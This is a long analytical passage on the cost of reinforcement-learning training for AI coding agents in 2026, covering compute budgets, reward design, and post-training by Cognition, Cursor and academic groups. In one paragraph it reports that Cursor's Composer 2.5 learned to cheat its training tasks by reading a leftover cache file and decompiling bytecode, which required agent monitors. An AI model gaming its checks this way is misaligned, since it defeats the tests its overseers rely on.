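That doesn't mean it used 13 times as much compute, because the GPU can work on other attempts while an agent waits for a test suite to finish. Attempts also wait in queues, sometimes for a long time when the system is busy updating the weights. For this reason, *Avalon-M1* (2026), which covers agents trained on projects such as rewriting the Redis database in Rust, doesn't use elapsed time to measure agents' work. It divides the number of tokens written by a fixed rate of 19 per second, then adds the time the tools spend running.

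Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a trillion-parameter reasoning model, mentions an RL job on 4,864 GB300 chips. If the run in Lambert's chart was that large, it could use 7 million chip-minutes that day. A million rollouts would then have used an average of 7 chip-minutes each, or less if the chart covers only a sample of the day's work.

At 19 tokens per second, 7 minutes is about 8,000 tokens and 93 minutes is about 106,000. These estimates are rough because the rate comes from a different team, and because an agent spends part of its time running tools but also reads text it did not write. The calculations below use 8,000 tokens for a mathematics answer and 100,000 for a coding attempt.

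Lambert thinks the longer attempts probably involve millions of tokens. That count may include repeats, because an agent sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. If the history grows steadily to 100,000 tokens over 249 turns, the model receives about 12 million tokens, most of them repeats. The system can store its earlier work on the repeats in a prefix cache. Microsoft AI reports that 97% to 98% of input tokens come from the cache in its production runs, which would leave about 250,000 to 375,000 tokens to compute in this example. A small team whose software lacks a good cache would pay to process many of the repeats again.

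### Where the money goes

Attempts at the same kind of task vary greatly in length, and failures tend to be the longest, so a developer often pays the most for attempts that earn no reward. In *Libra*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B repair code from R2E-Gym, a public collection of software tasks. One attempt took 8 tool calls and 7,363 tokens. Another took 9 calls but 21,220 tokens, because the tools returned 12,461 tokens of output. In two others, commands failed and the model kept diagnosing and retrying until it reached the limit of 40,960 tokens, after 46 and 50 calls.

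Long attempts also use more memory, because the KV cache, the stored record of the text so far, grows with every token. In Microsoft AI's model, one layer stores 4,096 bytes per token (8 heads, each with 128 numbers for a key and 128 for a value, at 2 bytes per number). If all 78 layers kept the whole text, a full context of 262,144 tokens would take 84 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. In practice, five of every six layers look back only 512 tokens, which reduces the total to 14 gigabytes. With this design, an 8,000-token answer needs about half a gigabyte.

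When fewer attempts fit on a chip, fewer share each fetch of the model's weights. Chen and colleagues measured the effect with Qwen3-32B. When outputs grew from 1,000 tokens to 32,000, generating a batch took 95 times as long, or about three times as long per token. Updating the weights took only 3.9 times as long. This is why agent training needs so many chips for generation. In Microsoft AI's largest job, 4,096 chips ran the model and 768 trained it.

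Some of those chips then sit idle while the slowest attempts finish. In the R2E-Gym tests, the longest 10% of attempts accounted for more than half of the generation time. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that GPUs could be idle for up to 60% of each training iteration, even in a small run with a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs.

Every coding attempt also needs its own sandbox until the attempt ends. At 93 minutes each, 1,000 attempts take 1,550 sandbox-hours. Sandboxes run on ordinary processors, so this would cost $155 at an assumed 10 cents an hour. Using the cheapest sandboxes may produce worse agents, though, if those sandboxes are less reliable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could be noticeably worse when their tools were made to fail at random during training.

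Training on web research often requires a language model to grade the attempts. If the grader is as large as the model in training and reads the full record of an attempt, grading takes about a quarter as much arithmetic as generating the attempt and training on it. The compute needed for monitoring also grows with the amount of text. At OpenAI, monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored.

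### One verdict after hours of work

With plain GRPO, the 249 turns of a software attempt share a single reward, and every token gets the same advantage. If an agent makes 240 sensible moves and then breaks the program, the update makes the sensible moves less likely too. Training has to compare many attempts to separate the good moves from the bad.

Toby Ord points out that a model gets a correction at every token in pretraining, but at most one bit of information per attempt in RL with a pass-or-fail reward, however long the attempt is. He estimated that RL therefore provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per unit of training than pretraining.

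The exact number of bits depends on the success rate p, because a result that everyone expected carries little news:

bits per attempt = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds 50% of the time, 0.29 bits at 5%, and 0.08 bits at 1%. Suppose a model succeeds on half of 8,000-token mathematics problems and on 5% of 100,000-token coding tasks. It gets one bit per 8,000 tokens of mathematics and one per 350,000 tokens of coding. If a token of pretraining text provides about 2 bits, which is only a plausible guess, RL on mathematics provides 1/16,000 as much information per token as pretraining, and RL on coding provides 1/700,000 as much. Both ratios fall within Ord's range.

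The calculation gives an upper limit on the information in the rewards, but a model can improve a lot from little information. The correctness rewards for R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers carried at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte, yet its AIME score rose fivefold. That little information is less likely to be enough when a task requires something the base model rarely or never does.

Making more attempts at each task gives a developer other attempts to compare each one with, though it doesn't raise the number of bits per token. It also helps the developer identify which tasks are worth the money. Microsoft AI first makes 16 attempts at a task and adds another 128 only if the success rate falls within a chosen range, so a task that is too hard gets 16 attempts instead of 144.

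Developers can also give partial credit. Wu and colleagues tested this on TravelPlanner, in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and has to write an itinerary that satisfies a traveler's budget and preferences. They compared four rewards on models of three sizes. "Sum" added up credit for each requirement, "macro" gave credit only for whole categories of requirements, and "success" paid only for a perfect plan. "Curriculum" moved from the first kind of reward to the last during training. Success rates on the 1,000 test queries were:

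| Model | Before RL | Sum | Macro | Success | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a pure success reward is suboptimal, but it scored only 1.1 to 3.3 points below the best alternative at every model size, and with 1,000 queries much of that gap could be chance. The models didn't need much partial credit, probably because supervised fine-tuning had already taught them to succeed sometimes. At a 19.7% success rate, a group of 8 attempts contains at least one success 83% of the time. Without the fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.1% of the time, so fewer than one group in a hundred would have contained a success.

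The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the sum reward, which gives partial credit, did best at travel planning, but its average score on seven question-answering tests fell from 41.9% before RL to 36.7% after. With the macro reward, the average rose to 42.9%.

A more ambitious approach is to work out which steps mattered. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) does this for coding agents by forking the sandbox partway through an attempt, running the rest again, and using the outcomes to estimate what a step was worth. With the same hardware and time, the resulting agent solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, against 36.7% for plain GRPO. This five-point gain is a fairer comparison than the number of ordinary attempts. The agent reached GRPO's level with roughly a third to a quarter as many, but that count leaves out the forked attempts, which took 133 of the run's 321 GPU-hours.

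Rewarding agents for intermediate steps can also keep their attempts shorter. In *SWE-MILE* (2026), attempts grew more slowly during training when agents earned credit for milestones as well as the final outcome than when they were rewarded for the outcome alone.

Such methods often fail to help outside the setting that suits them. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares plain GRPO with ten methods that give a model feedback on its individual steps. In each method, the teacher is a copy of the model that sees extra information during training. The tests covered household tasks, science experiments, shopping and search, with models of three sizes. Every method beat GRPO in at least one setting, but only two of the ten beat it on average, by 4.6 and 1.7 points.

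### One update on each kind of task

Together, the differences in length, memory and success rate quickly make training on long tasks more expensive. This comparison estimates the cost of one update of a 14-billion-parameter model like the Berkeley group's, with 64 tasks and 16 attempts at each. The estimate has to include attention this time, because attention is a minor part of the computation for an 8,000-token answer but exceeds the rest at 100,000 tokens. In a model with 40 layers and a width of 5,120, it adds about 4 × 40 × 5,120 FLOP per token for each earlier token in the text.

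| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Tokens in 1,024 attempts | 8.2 million | 102 million |
| FLOP for generation and training | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPU-hours at 5% utilization | 5.8 | 159 |
| GPU cost at $2.74 an hour | $16 | $435 |
| Sandboxes at 10 cents an hour | almost nothing | $159 |
| Total | $16 | $594 |
| Success rate (assumed) | 50% | 5% |
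| Groups with both successes and failures | 64 | 36 |
| Cost per such group | $0.25 | $16.60 |

The coding update uses 12.5 times as many tokens and 28 times as much computation as the mathematics update, and costs 37 times as much. Counting only the groups the model learns from, the cost per group is about 67 times as high. Two hundred updates would cost about $3,000 for mathematics and $119,000 for coding.

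The 5% utilization assumed for both is probably too high for coding, because generation slows down on long texts. But an agent reads many of its tokens instead of writing them, and chips process text much faster when reading. The success rate matters as much as either of these effects. If the model solved half of the coding tasks too, the ratio would fall from 67 to 37.

### How far better software lowers the bill

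Most of the savings come from keeping chips busy, because much of the waste is time spent waiting. The usual remedy is asynchronous training, in which some chips keep generating attempts while others update the weights. Training becomes unstable if the attempts come from a model that is too far out of date, so many systems let the generating model lag by only one version. That is often not enough to keep the chips busy while the slowest attempts finish.

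*APRIL* (2025) shortens the wait for long attempts by starting more attempts than it needs. Once enough have finished, the system stops the others and continues them in a later step. This raised generation throughput by up to 44%. Tian and colleagues object that putting off the long attempts may change the mix of data in each update.

The paper's own system, ReFlow, reuses recent attempts when there are too few new ones to fill a batch. Reusing a fixed share of the previous step's attempts slowed learning and produced a worse model, so ReFlow chooses which attempts to reuse and limits their age. It also moves GPUs between generation and training within seconds. On up to 128 GPUs, it processed up to 2.06 times as much training data per hour as other systems and produced comparable or better models.

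Chen and colleagues' system, Libra, tries to predict which attempts will become long. After a failed command or a large output, which are warning signs, it moves the attempt to a better-suited group of GPUs. In tests on eight A800s, running a separate copy of the model on each GPU was faster for short texts, at 1,852 tokens per second against 591 for one copy split across all eight. For texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, the split copy was faster, at 1,220 against 430. Using both arrangements, and moving GPUs between generation and training as needed, Libra increased throughput by up to 4.2 times. Rewards reached the same level up to 2.7 times as fast, which matters more to a buyer than throughput.

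*SPROUT* (2026) avoids repeating the earlier turns of an attempt. It saves the sandbox and the agent's context after every turn, so a new attempt can start from any earlier turn, and a checker helps choose which one. If an agent goes wrong at turn 200 of 249, a second attempt from there costs about a fifth as much as starting again.

These gains are the best results from each paper, and multiplying them would overstate the combined gain, because several systems remove the same idle time. If GPUs are idle for 60% of the time, removing all of that idle time makes training 2.5 times faster. Even multiplying the best results of Libra and ReFlow gives less than a ninefold gain, well short of the 28-fold difference in computation between the two updates. Most of these methods also speed up RL on mathematics, so they reduce the cost of both kinds of training more than they narrow the gap between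 them. They still help small teams, since Chen and colleagues have published Libra's code.

### What a small budget still buys

Academic groups have kept training agents despite these costs, mainly by choosing shorter tasks and smaller models. DeepSWE, which the Agentica project and Together AI released in July 2025, was a software run in the middle of the range. They trained Qwen3-32B with RL alone on 4,500 R2E-Gym tasks, using 64 H100s for six days, or 9,216 GPU-hours. At $2.74 an hour, that costs about $25,000. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about 20 points, to 42.2%.

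| Run | Computing | Cost at $2.74 an hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 64 H100s for six days | $25,000 | 42.2% on SWE-bench Verified |
| *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* | 8 H100s for 40 hours | $880 | 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified |
| Wu and colleagues, 7B model | about 130 GPU-hours (estimate) | $360 (estimate) | 62.8% on TravelPlanner |
| Zhong and colleagues, average run | 92 H800-hours | $250 | mixed |

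The $880 run and DeepSWE started from different models, so the $880 run is not 28 times better value. The $880 paid for the last stage of training and a five-point advantage over GRPO. More compute alone would have achieved little for GRPO, since extending the GRPO run from 24,000 attempts to 37,824 raised its score only from 36.4% to 36.7%. Each attempt in the extended run cost only about 2 cents, so it must have been much cheaper than the 100,000-token attempts in the worked comparison.

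The TravelPlanner figure is an estimate based on the training recipe. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 queries, with 8 attempts at each and 5 passes through the data, for a total of 40,000 attempts. If these were as long as the 10,300-token examples used for fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which takes 130 GPU-hours at 5% utilization. At 1% utilization, training would cost about $1,800. It raised the model's score from 19.7% to 62.8%, while Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model, scores below 15% on the same test. A small group can evidently train a model that beats much larger general models at one well-defined job. But TravelPlanner is unusually convenient, because its tools search a database on the same machine at no cost and the example attempts averaged 9 tool calls, compared with 249 turns for Microsoft AI's software tasks.

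Wu and colleagues also found that about 1,000 training queries of mixed difficulty gave the best balance of performance on travel planning and other tasks, which is encouraging for groups that can't afford many tasks.

A cheap run can also produce nothing useful. In the science experiments of Zhong and colleagues, eight of the eleven training methods left the 2-billion-parameter model with the same score, 0.83 out of 100, in every repetition, probably because the models had settled on the same useless behavior. Plain GRPO reached 32 with the 4-billion-parameter model. One such failure is tolerable at $250 a run, but the full comparison took 132 runs and 12,124 GPU-hours, or about $33,000.

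Longer software tasks require a cluster. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a run on 64 H200s with open-source software. The agent could write up to 65,536 tokens in one turn and use a context of 262,144 tokens. Even at the H100 price, 64 GPUs cost about $4,200 a day. Many companies and some universities could pay that for a week or two.

Microsoft AI trains at a much larger scale. One day on its 4,864 chips uses about 117,000 GPU-hours, four-fifths of what DeepSeek used for all of R1. That day costs $320,000 at the H100 price, which is too low for GB300s. Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI* reports that the company's training system now supports runs of weeks or months on thousands of GPUs. Four weeks at the same daily rate would cost $9 million. MAI-Thinking-1 solved 73.5% of SWE-bench Verified, about 31 points more than either academic coding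 run, but it also had a much larger base model.

Agent tasks are getting longer. SWE-Marathon, one of the tests in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, gives agents up to 10 hours to build complete software systems. At 19 tokens per second, a 10-hour attempt could reach 684,000 tokens. With the 14-billion-parameter model from the worked comparison, that attempt would cost about $3 if the agent regularly discarded old text and $13 if it kept everything. Two hundred updates of 1,024 attempts each would cost between $600,000 and $2.7 million, excluding sandbox costs, and a model that small would probably fail nearly every attempt.

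## Companies and academics that post-train open weights in 2026

Two American companies, Cognition and Cursor, repeatedly trained coding agents from other developers' open weights in 2026. Both published scores for the base models and for their own, so readers can see the effect of the added training. Academic groups did similar work on much smaller models for a few thousand dollars.

### Cognition and the Kimi models

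Cognition sells Devin, an agent that takes on whole programming jobs. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company expanded its systems to allow about a hundred times more compute than before. SWE-1.6 started from the same pretrained model as SWE-1.5, and the previewed checkpoint scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. The run was unfinished and may not have used all the new capacity, which may explain why the gain looks small.

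Cognition then switched to Moonshot's Kimi models. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) started from Kimi K2.7, which had already undergone extensive RL. Their further RL raised its score from 30.1% to 42.3% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a test of code quality, and from 72.7% to 81.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. They see this as evidence against a "post-training ceiling", the idea that a heavily trained model has little left to gain.

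SWE-2 followed in September, trained from the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives these scores, in percent:

| Test | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.0 | 44.2 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 37.7 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6 | 21.5 | 27.3 | 57.9 |

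(DeepSWE 1.1 is a benchmark, not the 2025 training run of that name.)

Cognition's RL raised K3's score by 4.5 to 5.8 points on each of the four tests. On three of them, switching to the new base added more points than the RL did. On DeepSWE, K3 scored 30.8 points more than SWE-1.7 before Cognition trained it. A developer who had done no training since July could have overtaken SWE-1.7 on every test in the table by downloading K3.

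Cognition reported all these scores itself, and it also created FrontierCode. A company that applies its own idea of good code to both its training and its test has an advantage on that test, even if it builds the test carefully. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* does describe a careful process, with more than 20 open-source maintainers, 40 hours of work per task and a manual review of each task. The Main set also has only 100 tasks. With three attempts at each, the standard error of a model's score could be as high as 2.9 points, so a 5.8-point gain is weak evidence by itself. The similar gains on the other tests make it more believable.

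Cognition trained SWE-2 to save money as well as to solve problems. The reward for an attempt is:

R = S − λC

The reward for an attempt is S − λC, where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, C is the cost of the attempt, and λ sets how much cost matters. Each level of reasoning effort has its own λ, and one RL run trains all the levels, whereas Moonshot had trained separate specialists for K3. Suppose λ is 0.1 per dollar at low effort. A correct solution then gets a reward of 0.8 if it costs $2 and 0.5 if it costs $5. If λ is 0.02 at high effort, the rewards are 0.96 and 0.90, so working longer lowers the reward only slightly.

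Cognition sets each λ to the slope of K3's success-versus-cost curve at that effort level. If the model spends slightly more and its success rate rises along that curve, its average reward stays the same. It can raise the reward only by succeeding more often at the same cost or equally often at a lower cost.

The company also tripled its number of training environments and used earlier checkpoints of SWE-2 to help make the checks harder to cheat. It has not published the cost of the environments or the GPU-hours.

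Eleven weeks later, Cognition released another model trained from K3 with RL alone. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) reports much larger gains, on newer versions of some of the tests:

| Test | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 | 65.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 47.3 |
| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 32.5 | 54.9 | 38.8 | 73.1 |
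| ExploitGym | 12.1 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 34.5 |

More RL on the same K3 base doubled SWE-2's score on terminal tasks, so K3's weights were not what limited it in September. Cognition attributes much of the gain in coding to training for general intelligence and long workflows. The same training made the model better at exploiting security flaws, which ExploitGym tests. On Terminal-Bench, though, SWE-2.1 was still almost 10 points behind K3.1, Moonshot's own update.

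### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 9, 2026) makes the unusually strong claim that Cursor scaled RL 20-fold on the pretrained model behind Composer 1, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining that base model. If nearly all that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL had already used more than about 5% as much compute as pretraining. Cursor did not name the base model, so outsiders cannot convert the claim into FLOP, and it would be much less impressive if the base were small.

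The base of Composer 2, released in March, is public. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names it as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large collection of text dominated by code, then used RL on tasks that imitated real sessions in its editor. The report gives two scores for K2.5 on each public test, one that Cursor measured with its own software and one that Moonshot had published:

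| Test | K2.5, measured by Cursor | K2.5, published by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0% | none | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% |

The training added either 8.6 or 0.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, depending on which baseline is right, and at least 10.9 points on Terminal-Bench. The largest gain was on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions. Of these tests, CursorBench is the most similar to both the product Cursor wants to sell and the training.

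Cursor also applied the same RL to three checkpoints of a smaller Qwen model, each with a different amount of continued pretraining on code. Checkpoints with lower prediction error on code had higher reward after RL, the same pattern that Shen and colleagues found in chess. Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during RL, which is evidence against the view that RL only makes a model repeat solutions it could already find.

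After users discovered that Composer 2 was built on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model went into the base (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). His statement implies that Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used on the base.

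That ratio gives a rough estimate of what Cursor's compute cost. If K2.5 was pretrained on between 14.8 trillion tokens, like DeepSeek-V3, and 33 trillion, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its 32 billion active parameters imply 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining, and Cursor used three times that. Cursor would have needed 7 million to 15 million GPU-hours at the FLOP per GPU-hour that DeepSeek achieved with V3. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that is $19 million to $42 million. RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, which would raise the cost, while Cursor's newer chips and low-precision arithmetic would lower it. The split between continued pretraining and RL is not public.

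Cursor apparently spent more on specializing a Chinese model than DeepSeek may have spent on all the post-training of DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model. Even the lower figure for Cursor is about 35 times the $533,000 minimum for V3.2.

Composer 2.5 followed in May. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company used the same K2.5 checkpoint and 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from working code and the model in training has to rebuild it. The model learned to cheat, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and once by decompiling Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface. Cursor needed other agents to monitor the run for cheating.

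According to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of Composer 2.5's compute. That would be 5.7 times the base model's share, up from three times for Composer 2, so Cursor would have nearly doubled its own compute between the two models.

Some independent evidence suggests that the result was good. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents and first on a hard subset of SWE-Bench Pro. But Cognition, a competitor, measured Composer 2.5 at 71.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual, lower than the 73.7% Cursor reports for the older Composer 2. Such differences usually come from the software around the model or the test settings, and they are as large as some of the gains the companies announce.

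### How much money these companies have

Cursor and Cognition are both well-resourced companies. Cursor raised $2.3 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $29.3 billion, and its annualized revenue reportedly exceeds $2 billion. Cognition raised more than $1 billion in 2026 at a valuation above $26 billion, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026). Cognition reports annualized revenue of $492 million.

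Cognition needs money in large part because K3 is so large. Training all of K3's weights takes about 560 GPUs, and generating the attempts takes more. At the ratio of generation to training GPUs in Microsoft AI's largest RL job, K3 would need roughly 3,500 GPUs in all, which would cost about $7 million for a month at $2.74 per GPU-hour. Cognition may have paid much less, because it uses low-precision formats that save memory.

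Cursor could not afford what it wanted to do next. In June, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that the company was training a model from scratch with ten to twenty times more compute than its earlier ones. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. When Cursor (2026) announced the completed purchase in August, it emphasized its new access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". So one of the most successful companies to build on open weights has moved to pretraining its own models. Compute was one reason, and criticism of its Chinese base model may have been another.

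### Hired training and low-rank adapters

Renting a training system is cheaper than building one, and even Cursor rented for part of its work. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot saying that Cursor accessed K2.5 through Fireworks AI's hosted RL and inference platform under a commercial agreement. Fireworks ran the machines that generated the model's attempts, and Cursor ran the training.

The two sets of machines could be in different places. After each step, Cursor sent Fireworks only the changes to the weights. For a trillion-parameter model, these compressed to a few gigabytes, small enough to move between clusters in the United States and Europe through ordinary cloud storage. A smaller group could use the same method to combine GPUs from several providers when no single provider has enough.

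The main way to save memory is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model's layers consist largely of matrices of weights. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only parts that training changes:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains 26.2 million weights. B can have 5,120 rows and 32 columns, and A 32 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they contain 328,000 weights, or 1.25% as many as W. The developer chooses the number 32, which is called the adapter's rank.

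Frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer state, so they take one or two bytes each instead of 16. If K3's frozen weights took one byte each and its adapters had 1% as many parameters, holding the model in memory during training would take about 40 GPUs instead of about 560, not counting memory for the text.

LoRA cuts computation by only about a quarter. Training on a token usually takes 6 FLOP per parameter, and LoRA avoids the 2 that compute gradients for the frozen weights. Generating the token still takes another 2, so the total falls from 8 to about 6. Running time falls by less than a quarter because generation is usually the slower part. LoRA makes it possible to train a big model on a small cluster, but long rollouts remain expensive.

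A small adapter may still be large enough for RL. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, so 100,000 attempts provide at most 100,000 bits. An adapter with 1% as many weights as a 14-billion-parameter model has 140 million trainable weights. Continued pretraining on a large body of code, which Cursor did, gives the model far more information to learn and is more likely to exceed what an adapter can store.

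Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, sells LoRA training through a service called Tinker. The customer writes the training loop and supplies the tasks and rewards, and the company runs the computation on its own GPUs. It charges by the token, at rates that depend on the model. Customers can share a frozen base model, so they don't have to rent a whole cluster for a short experiment.

By comparison, the Berkeley run cost about $11,500 for at most 26.8 billion tokens, or at least 43 cents per million tokens for generating and training together. If the answers averaged a quarter of the permitted length, the cost was $1.72 per million. A hosted service that charges more can still be the better choice for a group that would otherwise leave rented GPUs idle or spend weeks debugging its own system.

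A company can also hire people to help with the training as well as rent the computers. Cognition worked with a start-up called Applied Compute on a small model that finds bugs in code. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) compare it with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Introducing SWE-Check*, using the F1 score, which combines the share of reported bugs that are real with the share of real bugs that the model reports. On tasks like those in training, RL closed a gap of 0.09, and the small model matched Opus. On unfamiliar bug-finding tasks, the small model still trailed after RL reduced the gap from 0.49 to 0.29.

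### TMax, an academic recipe

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) used RL to train small open models to work in a terminal, and released the data, code and weights. The project is from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington.

They built 13,565 tasks without human task writers. A program chose a combination of field, skills, difficulty and other features, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a task to fit. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 76.4% of the first versions for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer, then rewrote the faulty tasks. Training on the repaired set improved a 9-billion-parameter model by 16.2 points on the easier of two tests, compared with 10.4 points for the original set.

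A run used eight H100 nodes for one to two days. With the usual eight GPUs per node, that is 1,500 to 3,100 GPU-hours, or $4,200 to $8,400 at $2.74 an hour. The team ran its sandboxes on its own cluster. Renting them would have cost about $3,150 for the 9-billion-parameter run, bringing the total to between $7,400 and $11,600. Each of the 500 steps used 256 attempts, so at that total an attempt cost 6 to 9 cents, about ten times as much as a mathematics answer in the Berkeley run.

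The gains, in percent, depended strongly on the starting model:

| Starting model | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion parameters | 7.1 → 18.2 | 1.9 → 5.3 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 33.6 → 54.3 | 15.5 → 24.6 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 49.4 → 65.6 | 20.5 → 29.6 |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion | 74.2 → 77.4 | 43.6 → 43.9 |

The gain of 0.3 points for the largest model is well within the margin of error. Ivison and colleagues attribute this to how much better Qwen 3.6 already was. If they are right, cheap RL stops producing worthwhile gains as developers train their open models more before release. SWE-1.7 and SWE-2.1 show that heavily trained models can still improve, but Cognition trained them with its own environments and a far larger budget. The 27-billion-parameter model was also much better before extra training than the 9-billion-parameter model was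 after it, so a group able to run the larger model would have done better to download it than to train the smaller one.

The skills carried over to other work. The 9-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.2% to 55.3%. Its score on two years of AIME problems rose from 72.2% to 93.3%, partly because the model learned to use the terminal for geometry. The model also improved by at least 8 points when the team tested it with other software for running agents.

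The group's training also worked without a stronger model to write the tasks. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model wrote and repaired 3,100 tasks itself, and training on them raised its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from 20.5% to 27.3%.

The published run was only a small part of the work. To compare TMax's tasks with twelve other collections, the team trained the 9-billion-parameter model once on each of the thirteen, for roughly $55,000 to $109,000 in GPU time at the same rate. Many runs collapsed after about 300 steps, and sometimes only more reliable sandboxes fixed the problem. Later groups can avoid some of this work. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) calls the TMax release "instrumental" to its work.

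### One field or a whole model

Lambert, a TMax co-author, argued in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming less accessible, as pretraining was in early 2023. TMax is consistent with that claim because it improves only small models, and at only one kind of work.

Complete post-training has become harder as recipes have grown. Lambert says the standard recipe of 2022 and 2023 had three stages (SFT, a reward model and RL), whereas labs now train many specialist models and merge them. A group that wants only a coding agent needs no tasks in medicine or law, no graders for essays and no merging stage. Cursor says it specialized Composer 2 entirely in coding, and Cognition's published results for SWE-2 and SWE-2.1 cover programming, terminal work and security. These sources give no evidence that either company could start from K3's base weights and rebuild its abilities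 in other fields.

The companies may not have wanted to train for more than coding. They sell coding tools, and Moonshot had already paid to give their base models general abilities. Their choice to specialize is therefore weak evidence that they could not have afforded more. Better evidence for Lambert's view is that Cursor later joined a company with vastly more compute when it wanted a larger model that would work beyond coding.

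The cases suggest that improving a model in one field need not be expensive. Training a model in terminal skills cost a university group about $10,000 per run, and Cognition matched closed models on several coding tests without doing any pretraining. Further improving a model that was already very good was expensive.

Lambert's comparison with pretraining also has a limit, because a group that cannot afford complete post-training can still download a model that has already had it. K3 was released with general post-training already done. A less-resourced actor would have to do that training itself only if developers released base weights alone, or if it wanted a better general model than any they had released.

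## Copying the results of expensive training by distillation

A developer who trains a model with RL pays to search for approaches that work. Someone who distills the finished model can skip the failed approaches and train their own model on only the successful ones.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) measures how much compute distillation saves on a single model. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL for 70 steps. They then trained the original base model to match the RL-trained version, which took fewer than 10 steps. Distillation also used shorter answers and smaller batches, so it needed 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

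Part of the saving comes from getting more feedback per answer. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores every token, while a pass-or-fail reward gives one result for the whole answer.

### Imitating text and scoring tokens

The cheap copies of early 2025, such as s1, imitated reasoning that a teacher model had written. This method needs nothing from the teacher except text, but the student practices only in situations the teacher got into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has seen no examples of how to continue, and errors build up over a long answer.

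In on-policy distillation, the student generates an answer, including any mistakes. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given each token. Scoring an answer this way takes much less chip time than generating one, and the teacher can score one answer while the student generates others. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that scoring added almost nothing to the running time.

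Training tries to reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. At each point in the text it is:

D = Σ S(v) × ln(S(v) ÷ T(v))

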